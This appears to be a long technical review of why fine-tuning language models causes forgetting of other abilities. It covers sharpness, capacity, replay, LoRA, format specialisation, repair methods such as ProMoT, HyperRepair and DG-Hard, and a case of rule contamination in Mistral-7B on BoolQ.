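
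That limit equals 2 divided by the curvature. A model's sharpness is its largest curvature in any direction, and increasing it has a similar effect to raising the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues confirmed that sharper versions of OLMo drifted faster at the same learning rate. The full Hessian of a model with billions of weights is too large to compute, so they estimated sharpness by adding tiny random noise to every weight and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed.

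Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle into a narrower, sharper valley of the loss. Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B were both pretrained with a learning rate that stayed flat for a long time and then fell. Their estimated sharpness was steady during the flat phase and rose steeply afterwards, and forgetting in SmolLM3-3B jumped at the same point. This would explain an earlier finding, known as catastrophic overtraining, that a model with longer pretraining can end up worse after fine-tuning than one with less.

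The evidence for causation is weaker than the pattern suggests. Rofin and colleagues resumed the pretraining of SmolLM3-3B for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decay halfway through, and the two runs had similar sharpness throughout. They suspect that the runs were too short or that the change in training text interfered. The small English and Spanish models of Marek and colleagues give the causal claim some support. At the same pretraining loss, the models pretrained at a higher learning rate forgot less. That experiment varied the pretraining rate directly but didn't measure sharpness.

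### Spare capacity

Marek and colleagues also tested whether models forget because they have to delete something old to fit something new. They cite estimates that a transformer, the standard type of language model, can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, which gives a model with 6 million weights room for at most 3 megabytes. They pretrained one such model on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, about 17,000 tokens per weight, and a second on only 20 tokens per weight, a typical ratio when the aim is to use computing power efficiently. Then they fine-tuned both on Spanish with a penalty for changing the models' existing predictions.

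The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without losing English. The heavily trained model improved its Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of the penalty determined how much English it lost for a given gain in Spanish. In related runs with a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models never reached the target loss on the new language, even after 100 epochs. With a weak penalty they all reached it, but with severe forgetting. Larger models that started from the same pretraining loss forgot less.

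Changing the learning rate would not fix a shortage of storage capacity. But such a shortage occurs only when the model is nearly full and the new task requires storing a lot, as learning a language does. The song-matching data has 156 yes/no answers, which contain at most 156 bits, while a model with seven billion weights would hold roughly 14 to 28 billion bits. Lack of capacity can hardly be why Mistral-7B lost half its TyDiQA score.

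Small models can also forget tasks that need very little room. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million weights on four kinds of three-digit problem in turn: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1000. Each problem begins with the name of its task, as in "add 3 4 7 | 5 8 9 = 0 9 3 6", so the four rules never contradict each other. Yet as the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. All four datasets are rule-bearing synthetic data, and so were the template data and the number dictionaries that did Mistral-7B no harm on most tests. A clear rule therefore doesn't protect a model's other abilities by itself. (Accuracy also can't show whether the model lost the ability to add or sorted the digits of addition problems instead.)

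### Replay

The collapse on the arithmetic tasks disappeared when Marek and colleagues added replay. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model, had it generate examples of the earlier tasks, and mixed these into the training. They stored no old data, and the model kept its accuracy on all four tasks.

Replay changes the quantity that training lowers:

L_total = L_new + λ × L_replay

Here λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. L_replay can be the ordinary next-token loss on the replayed text. Or it can be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the fine-tuned model's probabilities with the base model's at each position in the text:

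KL = Σ p_base(t) × log [p_base(t) / p_new(t)], summed over every possible next token t

At the start of fine-tuning the two models agree completely, so the KL divergence between them is at its minimum, zero. Its Taylor expansion around that point has no first-order term and begins with ½ Δᵀ F Δ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which Liu and colleagues use to approximate the Hessian. Adding a KL penalty to the training objective is therefore close to adding the curvature term itself, and it steers the optimiser toward changes that teach the new task and leave the old predictions in place.

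To test replay in ordinary language modelling, Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With plain fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot much of the original text. It forgot least with the KL penalty, and it made little difference whether the replayed text was real or self-generated. Replay also let small models train at high learning rates without much forgetting, so they reached the target loss sooner.

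Developers more often start from a chat model whose pretraining text is secret. Marek and colleagues worked around this for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, by prompting it with only the marker that begins a text. It produced passages resembling its pretraining data, such as the title of a medical trial, a history of the Cinderella story and the opening lines of a Python program. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and tracked its average accuracy on MMLU and two other question sets.

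Plain fine-tuning lowered that average, and the KL penalty on the self-generated text prevented almost all of the drop. So did the KL penalty on text from another open model's pretraining data. Training on that other model's data with the ordinary next-token loss, however, caused more forgetting than using no replay. A plausible reason is that the next-token loss teaches the model another new kind of text, whereas the KL penalty only keeps its existing predictions from changing.

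This is the only replay experiment here on a model with a billion weights, and it covers a single task. Marek and colleagues also measured the gain by how well the model predicted the next token of Verilog, which doesn't show whether its programs work. Still, replay preserved abilities in four quite different settings without slowing learning much. So most of the forgetting in those settings was avoidable, and came from a training objective with no term for the old tasks.

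### Does LoRA reduce interference?

LoRA's low-rank update can still oppose another task's gradient or move along directions of high curvature, so only experiments can show whether LoRA protects the model's other abilities.

The best-known answer is in the title of a paper by a different Biderman from the one whose team studied question formats. Dan Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, on code and on mathematics, using both raw text and question-and-answer pairs. They measured forgetting as the average accuracy on HellaSwag, the pronoun test WinoGrande and a set of school science questions. These are some of the scores after training, in per cent:

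| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python code, 20 billion tokens | 54.5 | 61.7 (rank 256) |
| Coding questions and answers | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Web pages about mathematics, 16 to 20 billion tokens | 61.3 | 61.6 (rank 256) |
| Maths questions and answers, 16 epochs | 55.9 | 56.7 (rank 256) |

LoRA's advantage in retention is large for code but less than one point for mathematics. After four epochs, the rank-64 LoRA model solved 41.7% of coding problems, compared with a best of 49.7% for full fine-tuning, so some of its better retention came from learning less. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on code and still forgot less. For maths questions, Dan Biderman and colleagues judged that full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off.

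To control for how much each model learned, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared models that were equally accurate on the new task. LoRA still generally forgot less than full fine-tuning, but it forgot more at high learning rates. They traced LoRA's forgetting to "intruder dimensions". A weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a direction and a strength, and intruder dimensions are strong patterns LoRA tends to add whose directions resemble none in the base model. In one Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on maths, scaling the strongest intruder in each matrix down to 30% of its size removed a third of the forgetting and reduced accuracy on maths by 0.1%.

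Experiments that train a model on several tasks in turn have given opposite results on whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on six tasks one after another, and its LoRA versions lost earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, as intruder dimensions accumulated. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the reverse for BERT, a similar model. Scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points under full fine-tuning and 0.6 under LoRA. But the LoRA models also finished with a lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%, because they had learned the tasks less well to begin with.

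Marek and colleagues report a result even less favourable to LoRA. In their run on 10 million tokens of mathematics, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot more. However, they used the same low learning rate, 0.00001, for every method, and LoRA is very sensitive to its settings. The result shows that learning less does not always mean forgetting less, but it is weak evidence of how a well-tuned LoRA run would have done.

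Much of this disagreement goes away when the comparison covers a range of learning rates. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the same maths questions as Dan Biderman's team, and GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, on maths, code and instructions. They plotted learning against forgetting for every learning rate at several points during training. For every LoRA model, there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. When they kept only the learning rate that taught the task best, they got the familiar result that LoRA forgets less. With full fine-tuning, that rate is higher than is good for retention, and lowering it closes the gap with LoRA.

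Liu and colleagues also found that how much a model forgets depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. GPT-2 models forgot least when fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining, whether that was AdamW or the newer Muon. Plain gradient descent caused far more forgetting for the same gain on the new task. They argue that each optimiser leaves the model in a valley of the loss with its own pattern of flat and steep directions, and that the same optimiser later tends to move the model along the flat ones.

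These experiments used old, mostly small models, so they don't settle how LoRA compares on current systems. But they suggest that LoRA's large advantage on MMLU in the maths experiment with Llama3-8B might have been much smaller if full fine-tuning had used a lower learning rate. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that plain LoRA still caused a substantial loss of earlier abilities. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for the old data recovered about four points.

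### Which pairs of tasks interfere

The agreement and curvature terms depend only on the directions of gradients, not on how similar the tasks' subjects are. Fine-tuning may therefore not follow the common-sense expectation that it mostly disturbs similar tasks and spares distant ones. A simple calculation shows how much similarity of subject and similarity of gradient direction can differ.

Suppose a model multiplies each of two numbers by its own weight and adds the results, and fine-tuning has to raise its output for the input (1, 1) by 1. Gradient descent on this example changes both weights equally, and the smallest change that works is adding 0.5 to each. The output for (1, 0) then rises by 0.5, and the output for (10, 0), which is much farther from (1, 1), rises by 5. The output for (1, −1) doesn't change.

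Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, a paper by researchers at Google, New York University and Northwestern University, generalise this to nonlinear models. They call the change in outputs on other inputs spillover, and they relate it to a quantity called tangent-space overlap. Consider all the weight changes of length 1 that the gradients of the fine-tuning examples can combine to produce. Each of them alters the outputs on the other inputs by some average squared amount, and the smallest of those amounts is γ², where γ is the overlap. They prove that

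spillover ≥ c × (γ r / σ)²

where r is the size of the error that fine-tuning has to correct, σ is the most that a unit weight change can alter the outputs on the fine-tuning examples, and c is a constant. If every available direction affects the other inputs, no route to the new answers avoids them.

This bound is a rigorous counterpart of the steady push in the one-weight sketch. It doesn't depend on the learning rate or on any penalty for moving the weights. Awasthi and colleagues confirmed this on small networks, where penalizing distance from the starting weights made the weights move much less, but spillover stayed large wherever the overlap was large. In another test, spillover was larger for inputs further from the fine-tuning examples.

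The proof covers squared error, a few examples and small weight changes, and the networks in the tests took inputs of only 80 numbers. The bound also weakens as the fine-tuning set grows. Nobody has yet used it to predict which benchmarks a real language model will do worse on. Spillover includes any change in the outputs, even harmless or helpful ones.

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a small transformer on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two cities or the angle that three cities form. The model saw only code numbers for the cities, never their coordinates, but it built an internal map of the world from the answers to the tasks. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, fine-tuned the model on one task involving them, and tested whether it could use them in the other six. The work also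 appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference as *Divergent Tasks Harm Integration Of New Entities Via Fine-Tuning*.

Fine-tuning on angles carried over to every other task, but fine-tuning on distances didn't carry over to any. Park then fine-tuned on all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to do as well as the better of its two tasks. Pairs that included distance often did worse than that, so adding correct distance examples made the other task's examples less effective. When Park read the new cities' coordinates off the model's internal map, the errors were nearly ten times larger if training had included distances. The model had apparently stored the new cities somewhere that the other tasks don't use.

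Distance also stood out before any fine-tuning. When Park trained separate models on one task each, the one that learned only distances arranged the cities least like the others. The similarity between two models' arrangements partly predicted how well fine-tuning on one model's task carried over to the other's. That is a correlation, and it rests mainly on one divergent task. The harm was to the spread of new knowledge rather than forgetting in the usual sense, because Park mixed pretraining data into the fine-tuning to protect the old skills.

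The outcome depends on the individual model as well as on the tasks. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 copies of a similar city model that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. Their pretraining losses ended within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning on the same new task, the models' accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. The models whose weights had moved least tended to do best. Yang and Park also tried penalising changes to the internal map during fine-tuning, and measured how much four of the models forgot of the original seven tasks. The penalty reduced forgetting in the model that had generalised best and made no difference in the other three.

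## Overfitting to the examples, the task and the answer format

Narayan and colleagues describe the harm from training on real song listings as overfitting. That word can mean at least three things:

- Memorisation is the textbook meaning. The model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new examples of the same task. Its training loss keeps falling while its loss on held-out examples starts to rise.
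- Task specialisation means that the model gets better at the fine-tuned task, including on new examples, and worse at other tasks.
- Format specialisation means that the model gives the fine-tuned task's kind of answer even when the prompt asks for another kind, such as replying "yes" to a request for a summary.

The textbook meaning of overfitting doesn't fit the song-matching experiment, because the model trained on real song pairs had the highest F1 on the 109 held-out test pairs (87.5, against 82.3 after template data and 69.6 before fine-tuning). It may still have memorised some of its 156 training pairs, and a shorter run might have done even better, but Narayan and colleagues don't report its score on the training pairs or at earlier points in the run.

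Their figures show task specialisation. The usual way to prevent memorisation, which is to stop training when the score on held-out examples of the task peaks, wouldn't have prevented it. A developer who checked only held-out song pairs would have seen an 18-point improvement.

Format specialisation could explain part of the loss on TyDiQA, because a model that replies "yes" to a question about a document usually gets no credit. But the template also trained Mistral-7B to reply "yes" or "no", and that model's TyDiQA score rose. Narayan and colleagues don't report how many TyDiQA replies were "yes" or "no", which would have helped to settle the matter.

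### Answering "True" to a trivia question

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, gave the first clear account of format specialisation and counted the replies that showed it. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual Google model with 13 billion weights, on RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to answer "True" or "False" to whether the first sentence implies the second. During training they also tested it on other tasks. Each test prompt included one solved example, which showed what kind of answer was needed.

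After 300 training steps, the model answered "True" or "False" to 90% of questions from TriviaQA, a general knowledge test. After 500 steps, it gave one of those two answers to more than 99% of prompts that asked for a German translation. Its TriviaQA score was 17.58% before fine-tuning and 0.15% after.

Wang and colleagues use "format" to mean anything the training sequences have in common, including language, length, style and punctuation. When they fine-tuned mT5 on English-to-French translation, its BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a human translation, from 0 to 100) on English-to-German translation fell from 8.8 to 0.2 with four solved examples in the prompt. A model that kept writing French would score about that low no matter how well it understood the English.

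The average again hides most of the damage. After fine-tuning on RTE, mT5 scored close to zero on six of the eight other tests, but its average over all eight fell only from 17.5 to 15.4. The other two, CB and WiC, have short labels as answers, like RTE. CB also resembles RTE in testing whether one sentence implies another, and the model's score on it rose by 27 points.

### Why a model learns the format first

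Early in fine-tuning, a model can greatly reduce its loss without using the content of the question. Suppose the correct answer is always "True" or "False", and the model initially gives each word a probability of 0.01 because it also gives probability to many other kinds of text. Its loss on each example is then 4.6. If it learns to give both words a probability of 0.5 after every prompt, its loss falls to 0.7. To reduce the loss further, it has to use the meaning of the sentences. Every example pushes the weights towards answering with one of the two words, whereas what the examples teach about meaning varies from one to the next.

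Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing gradients. They made a copy of RTE in which they shuffled the answers at random among the questions. The answers in the copy were still "True" or "False", but they no longer followed from the sentences, so a model could learn only the format from them. They then took one batch of questions, computed the gradient once with the real answers (g) and once with the shuffled answers (g_format), and measured how well the two directions agreed:

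cosine similarity = (g · g_format) / (|g| × |g_format|)

A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. At the first step the similarity was close to 1, so the real answers pushed the weights in almost the same direction as answers unrelated to the questions. After 400 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on RTE, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2. By then the model answered almost every trivia question with "True" or "False".

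The first measurement is strong evidence that the model specialises to the format first. The second is harder to interpret. After 400 steps the model already gets many RTE questions right, so shuffled answers also push it to unlearn what it has learned about the sentences, and that alone would make the gradients diverge. But the count of replies also supports the conclusion that format specialisation comes first. Stopping early therefore gives little protection against it, since most of the harm happens in the first few hundred steps.

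Learning a format can also raise a score without adding much ability. GPT-Neo-1.3B scored 0.0% on PIQA before fine-tuning and 52.7% after training on a template for two-option questions, but random guessing would score 50%. Without any fine-tuning, the model scored 48.5% when the prompt included three solved examples. The template had mainly taught it to reply with one of the two options.

### Storing the format in a removable prompt

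Wang and colleagues' remedy, ProMoT, gives the model somewhere else to store the format. It uses a soft prompt, which is a short series of trainable vectors that goes in front of the input, where the vectors for ordinary words would be. Training has two stages:

1. Freeze the model and train only the soft prompt on the new task. The prompt has few parameters, so it can learn what the answers look like but not everything the task requires.
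2. Freeze the soft prompt, leave it in place, and fine-tune the model. The prompt already makes the model answer in the right format, so the remaining loss comes mostly from the content of the task.

Afterwards, the user uses the soft prompt only for the fine-tuned task. The table shows scores for mT5 XXL on seven of the eight other tests, with one solved example in each prompt. XSum and WikiLingua are summarisation tests. In WiC, the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

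| Test | Before fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning on RTE | ProMoT on RTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 17.58 | 0.15 | 17.64 |
| Web questions | 9.70 | 0.05 | 11.07 |
| English to German | 3.97 | 0.00 | 2.02 |
| XSum | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.02 |
| WikiLingua | 4.59 | 0.00 | 4.84 |
| CB | 46.43 | 73.21 | 66.07 |
| WiC | 49.69 | 50.00 | 51.41 |

ProMoT prevented nearly all the losses except in translation. One prompt asked for a summary of a news story about Lewis Hamilton winning the Italian Grand Prix. The original model wrote that Hamilton had won the British Grand Prix, the model with standard fine-tuning wrote "True", and the ProMoT model named the right race. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on entailment taught the model to stick to its source. The evidence for this is thin, because summarisation scores rose by less than a point. The average over all eight tests rose by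 2.6 points, and CB alone accounts for 2.5 of them.

This protection did not reduce accuracy on the fine-tuned task, RTE. ProMoT scored 92.78%, against 92.06% for standard fine-tuning, which amounts to two more correct answers out of 277. It also scored higher on two of the three other tasks that Wang and colleagues tried, and half a BLEU point lower on the third, French translation.

The control runs show that adding a prompt isn't enough by itself to protect the TriviaQA score. The score fell to 0.75% when Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, to 0.83% with a random, untrained soft prompt, and to 0.03% with a solved example in front of every training question. All three runs gave the model a cue that marked the RTE task, but none of the cues had learned the format before the model's own weights began to change.

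Varied formats in the training data also help. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 in the standard way on a mixture of RTE and French translation, it scored 15.76% on TriviaQA, almost as high as before fine-tuning. Adding the translation task stopped the model from answering trivia questions with "True", but its summarisation score on XSum still fell from 6.41 to 0.44.

All of these models had fewer than 15 billion weights, and mT5 answered questions poorly even before fine-tuning. More recent models show a similar pattern, however. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on SNIPS-7, a dataset for sorting requests to a voice assistant into seven types. The model's average over 12 multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 65.8 to 57.6. On three benchmarks where it had to write out a solution, its scores fell from 39.3 to 0.0 (MATH), from 56.1 to 1.8 (HumanEval,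 a programming test) and from 63.8 to 0.0 (MBPP, also a programming test). The model had probably started to write short labels in place of solutions, since learning to label requests can hardly have removed all its knowledge of programming while leaving most of its multiple-choice answers intact.

### Has the model lost the ability or only stopped using it?

ProMoT prevents the harm, so it can't show what remains in a model that has already been harmed. One way to find out is to try to restore the old ability. If the repair puts back part of the original weights, the ability may come from those weights, so success doesn't show that the fine-tuned weights kept anything. Repairs that use examples of the old task have a milder version of the same problem, because they may teach the ability again.

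In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) used models small enough to inspect. They pretrained a transformer on tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs in a string, with special tokens at the start to name the task and the letter. Then they fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a's, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. After fine-tuning on this data, its accuracy at counting a's collapsed, especially if it had seldom counted b's in pretraining. The researchers repaired such losses without using the original weights.

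They looked for the lost ability in three ways:

- They used examples of counting a's to find the neurons that most interfered with that task, and deleted them. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the counting of a's and made the model worse at counting b's.
- They trained a linear probe, a simple readout from the model's internal vectors, to report the number of a's. It usually succeeded about as well as it did on the model before fine-tuning. It did worse when fine-tuning had used a higher learning rate and counting b's had been rare in pretraining.
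- They fine-tuned the model again, this time on counting a's. It recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps if counting b's had been common in pretraining, and after about 3,000 steps if it had been rare. A control model that had learned to count b's but not a's in pretraining needed about 4,500 steps, and got there only at the higher learning rate.

Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning usually adds a small "wrapper" on top of an old ability and leaves the ability almost unchanged. The neuron deletions are the best evidence for this, because removing a few neurons is unlikely to teach a model to count. Retraining is weaker evidence in the hardest case, because 3,000 steps isn't far from the control's 4,500 and a partly damaged ability could also be relearned faster.

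They repeated the retraining test on models that write short children's stories in English. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. One model went from writing twists in 12% of its stories to 56% after 30 steps. A control model that had seen no twists in pretraining went from 12% to 31%. Almost all the percentages in this comparison are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, so the gap between the two models may be only four stories. The loss curves are more convincing, because the control never reached the loss that the other models reached within 300 steps.

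### Facts that come back without help

A repair that uses neither the original weights nor the old data would be even better evidence. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case where continuing the same fine-tuning was enough to repair the model. They taught a transformer facts about two groups of invented people, such as their hometowns and employers. The answers for group A came from one half of the possible answers, and those for group B came from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

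The model's recall of the facts about group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts. As it learned the new facts, much of its recall of A came back, although the training data never mentioned anyone from A. That knowledge must therefore have still been in the weights when recall was at its lowest. Recall then declined again, slowly and permanently.

Palit and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. The input vector for fact i is

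kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Here μ is a part that all facts share, eᵢ is a part specific to the fact, and α sets how much they have in common. Training on new facts moves the internal vector h of every old fact at a rate of approximately

−α × (average gradient of the new facts' loss with respect to their own internal vectors)

This movement is the same for all old facts. If all the new answers lie in one region of the vocabulary, it shifts every old fact towards that region, which hides the old answers but leaves the differences between the old facts nearly intact. Even at the lowest point, the simplified model ranked the right answer first within A's half of the vocabulary for most facts about A.

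The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step in transformers that rescales each internal vector to a fixed length. When the part of the vector shared across facts grows, rescaling shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. This helps at first, because the model's individual guesses about the new people are wrong. Once the model has learned the right answers, the large shared part interferes with them, and further training reduces it for old and new facts alike. The slow permanent decline comes instead from small changes specific to each fact, which keep accumulating.

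Format specialisation may be an extreme version of this shift. Every RTE answer is one of two words, and every training example pushes the model towards them. Palit and colleagues didn't test this because their experiments cover recall of facts.

They did find the collapse in a pretrained language model, OLMo 2 1B. When they taught it facts about invented people with randomly assigned answers, its recall of real facts fell, recovered and then eroded. When they taught it the makers of real products, its recall of the old facts fell and never recovered. They attribute the difference to product names, which hint at the maker, so the shared shift keeps helping the model even after it has learned the new facts. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of facts also differed in other ways.

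They edited the weights to show that the old facts were still recoverable in both cases. For each weight matrix, they computed the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights and subtracted the strongest single pattern in that difference (its top singular direction). This restored most of the old facts, whereas subtracting a random pattern of the same size had no effect. For the invented people, the recovery during training also shows that the model had kept the facts, but for the product makers the edit is the only evidence.

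### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Two 2026 methods try to repair models after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, and they differ in how much they rely on the original weights.

HyperRepair, a method from Tang and colleagues, leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and adds a small side network, about 0.13% of the model's size. This network uses the model's internal vectors to compute a correction, which it adds just before the model chooses the next token. A gate adjusts the size of the correction based on the prompt. Tang and colleagues trained the gate to open for general questions and close for questions from the fine-tuned task, so that the model keeps its new skill.

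They first trained a separate side network for each of nine fine-tuned models, using labelled examples from the training portions of the same 15 benchmarks later used for testing. Then they trained a second network, the HyperNet, to produce a side network for a model it hadn't seen. The HyperNet's input is a "fingerprint", the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' internal vectors on 150 general prompts. They did this for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and tested the results on models fine-tuned on three other tasks.

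The repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average score on the 15 benchmarks and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score on their own tasks. For Qwen, the average was 63.3 before fine-tuning, 54.0 after it and 61.2 after the repair. These are the scores of the Qwen model trained on SNIPS-7:

| Benchmark | Base model | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 12 multiple-choice tests | 65.8 | 57.6 | 61.5 |
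| MATH | 39.3 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| HumanEval | 56.1 | 1.8 | 36.0 |
| MBPP | 63.8 | 0.0 | 23.2 |

The return of the MATH score is good evidence that the fine-tuned model had kept most of its mathematical ability, because a side network with under ten million weights is unlikely to solve competition problems without drawing on what the larger model still computes. HyperRepair uses the original model only for the fingerprint. When Tang and colleagues removed the fingerprint and gave every Qwen model the same side network, the average general score fell by only 2.2 points.

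The 93.4% is less informative, because the side networks also learned from the benchmarks' training examples. The Qwen model fine-tuned on DROP, a reading comprehension dataset, scored 70.4 on a set of school science questions after the repair, compared with 51.4 for the base model. This new learning offsets losses elsewhere in the average. Training Llama on contract clauses cut its MMLU score from 64.0 to 28.1, close to the 25 that guessing would give, and the repair raised it only to 28.4. Either the model had lost that ability or the side network couldn't restore access to it.

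Abro and Tahir take the opposite approach in *Spectral Unforgetting*: their method, DG-Hard, starts from the original weights and adds back part of what fine-tuning changed. For each weight matrix it

1. subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the update,
2. splits the update into simple patterns, each with a strength (its singular value),
3. discards every pattern whose strength is below a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median strength, and
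4. adds the remaining patterns to the original weights.

The idea is that learning the task produces a few strong patterns, while random variation between training batches adds many weak ones that harm other abilities. The threshold comes from a theorem about the best way to recover a simple matrix obscured by random noise, so the method needs no data or further training.

Abro and Tahir tested it on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on seven tasks and measured on nine benchmarks. Of these 126 results, fine-tuning had lowered 30 by at least three points, raised 55 by at least three points and left 41 about the same. They scored the repair separately on the first two groups:

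healed = 100 × (repaired − fine-tuned) / (base − fine-tuned)

preserved = 100 × (repaired − base) / (fine-tuned − base)

On average, DG-Hard recovered 80.9% of the losses and preserved 73.1% of the gains, and the models kept 97.3% of their scores on the fine-tuned tasks. In the worst case, training Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 93.0% to 1.1%. DG-Hard recovered 87.6% of that loss, bringing the score back to about 82%.

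The result shows that most of the harm came from changes that the model didn't need for its new task. It doesn't show that the fine-tuned weights had kept the lost abilities, because the repair puts most of the original weights back, and putting all of them back would undo every loss.

It is less clear that the weak patterns were the cause. WiSE-FT, an older method that takes a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights, recovered 76.3% of the losses, within the margin of error of DG-Hard's figure. WiSE-FT shrinks strong and weak patterns equally, so much of the recovery may come simply from moving the model back towards its original weights. DG-Hard's main advantage was that it kept more of the gains, of which WiSE-FT preserved only 55.8%.

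Palit and colleagues instead found the harm in the strongest pattern of each update, which DG-Hard would normally keep. Shuttleworth and colleagues also traced much of LoRA's forgetting to strong patterns. Differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. Palit and colleagues taught OLMo new facts and measured its recall of old ones, and removing the strongest pattern also erased some of the new facts. Abro and Tahir worked with finished models trained on question-answering and reasoning tasks, where the strongest patterns may contain mostly useful learning.

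## Rule contamination: a learned rule applied where it does not belong

In rule contamination, a model gets worse at an unrelated task because it applies a rule from the narrow task to inputs where the rule doesn't hold. Suppose a model has learned to match products by counting shared words. It is then given a passage saying that tomatoes are fruits to a botanist and vegetables to a cook, and asked, "Are tomatoes vegetables to a botanist?" If it answers "yes" because every word of the question occurs in the passage, the answer is wrong but in the right format. Format specialisation would instead produce the wrong kind of reply, such as the name of a product.

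To establish rule contamination, a researcher has to show that the model's errors follow the learned rule, so that someone who knows the rule could predict which questions the model will get wrong. Wrong answers in the right format are not enough, because a model that had lost some ability would give them too.

### A matching rule and a reading test

Narayan and colleagues found the clearest candidate for rule contamination when they fine-tuned Mistral-7B only on the matching template, in which the answer is "yes" if two strings of random tokens have enough tokens in common. The model's BoolQ score fell by almost 19 points. They used the same option-probability program to test the model on seven other benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA, which contain school science questions, and LAMBADA, in which the task is to predict the last word of a passage.

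| Benchmark | Unmodified | After matching template | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 83.49 | 64.80 | −18.69 |
| ARC-Challenge | 54.10 | 57.25 | +3.15 |
| ARC-Easy | 79.50 | 82.37 | +2.87 |
| HellaSwag | 81.12 | 81.32 | +0.20 |
| LAMBADA | 75.59 | 74.60 | −0.99 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.40 | 44.20 | −0.20 |
| PIQA | 82.05 | 82.10 | +0.05 |
| WinoGrande | 73.88 | 74.19 | +0.31 |

The fall on BoolQ is more than 17 times its standard error. The average of the other seven benchmarks rose from 70.09 to 70.86, and only the gain on ARC-Easy is more than twice its standard error.

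BoolQ is the only one of the eight with yes-or-no answers, which the matching template also uses. Format specialisation can't explain the loss, because "yes" and "no" are the right kind of answer and the program only compares their probabilities.

Narayan and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on three other templates: picking one of five options, picking one of two, and filling a gap with one of two candidates. Like the matching template, these use random tokens, and the right answer depends on which tokens the inputs share. Yet the three models scored 82.5, 83.6 and 82.4 on BoolQ, close to the unmodified model. So neither random tokens nor an overlap rule is enough to cause the damage. The matching template is the only one of the four in which the overlap determines whether the answer is "yes" or "no".

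### Word overlap or a preference for one answer

Narayan and colleagues don't explain the drop. The model may now answer BoolQ partly by word overlap, leaning towards "yes" when the question and the passage share many words. Or fine-tuning may have shifted its preference between the two answers by about the same amount on every prompt. Only the overlap explanation would be rule contamination in the full sense.

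The fine-tuned model scored 64.8% on BoolQ, less than three points above the roughly 62% that a model would get by always answering "yes". This score doesn't show whether the model favors "yes", because a model that got every "no" question right and only 43% of the "yes" questions would score about the same. The share of "yes" replies would show which answer the model favors, but the paper doesn't report it.

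If the template's answers are balanced between "yes" and "no", it gives little reason to expect a strong preference for either. One result hints that they are balanced. Narayan and colleagues applied the template's rule to real song listings instead of random tokens, and the unmodified Mistral-7B scored 66.6. If that is an F1 score, as in their other song tests, it is what a model gets by always answering "yes" when half the pairs match.

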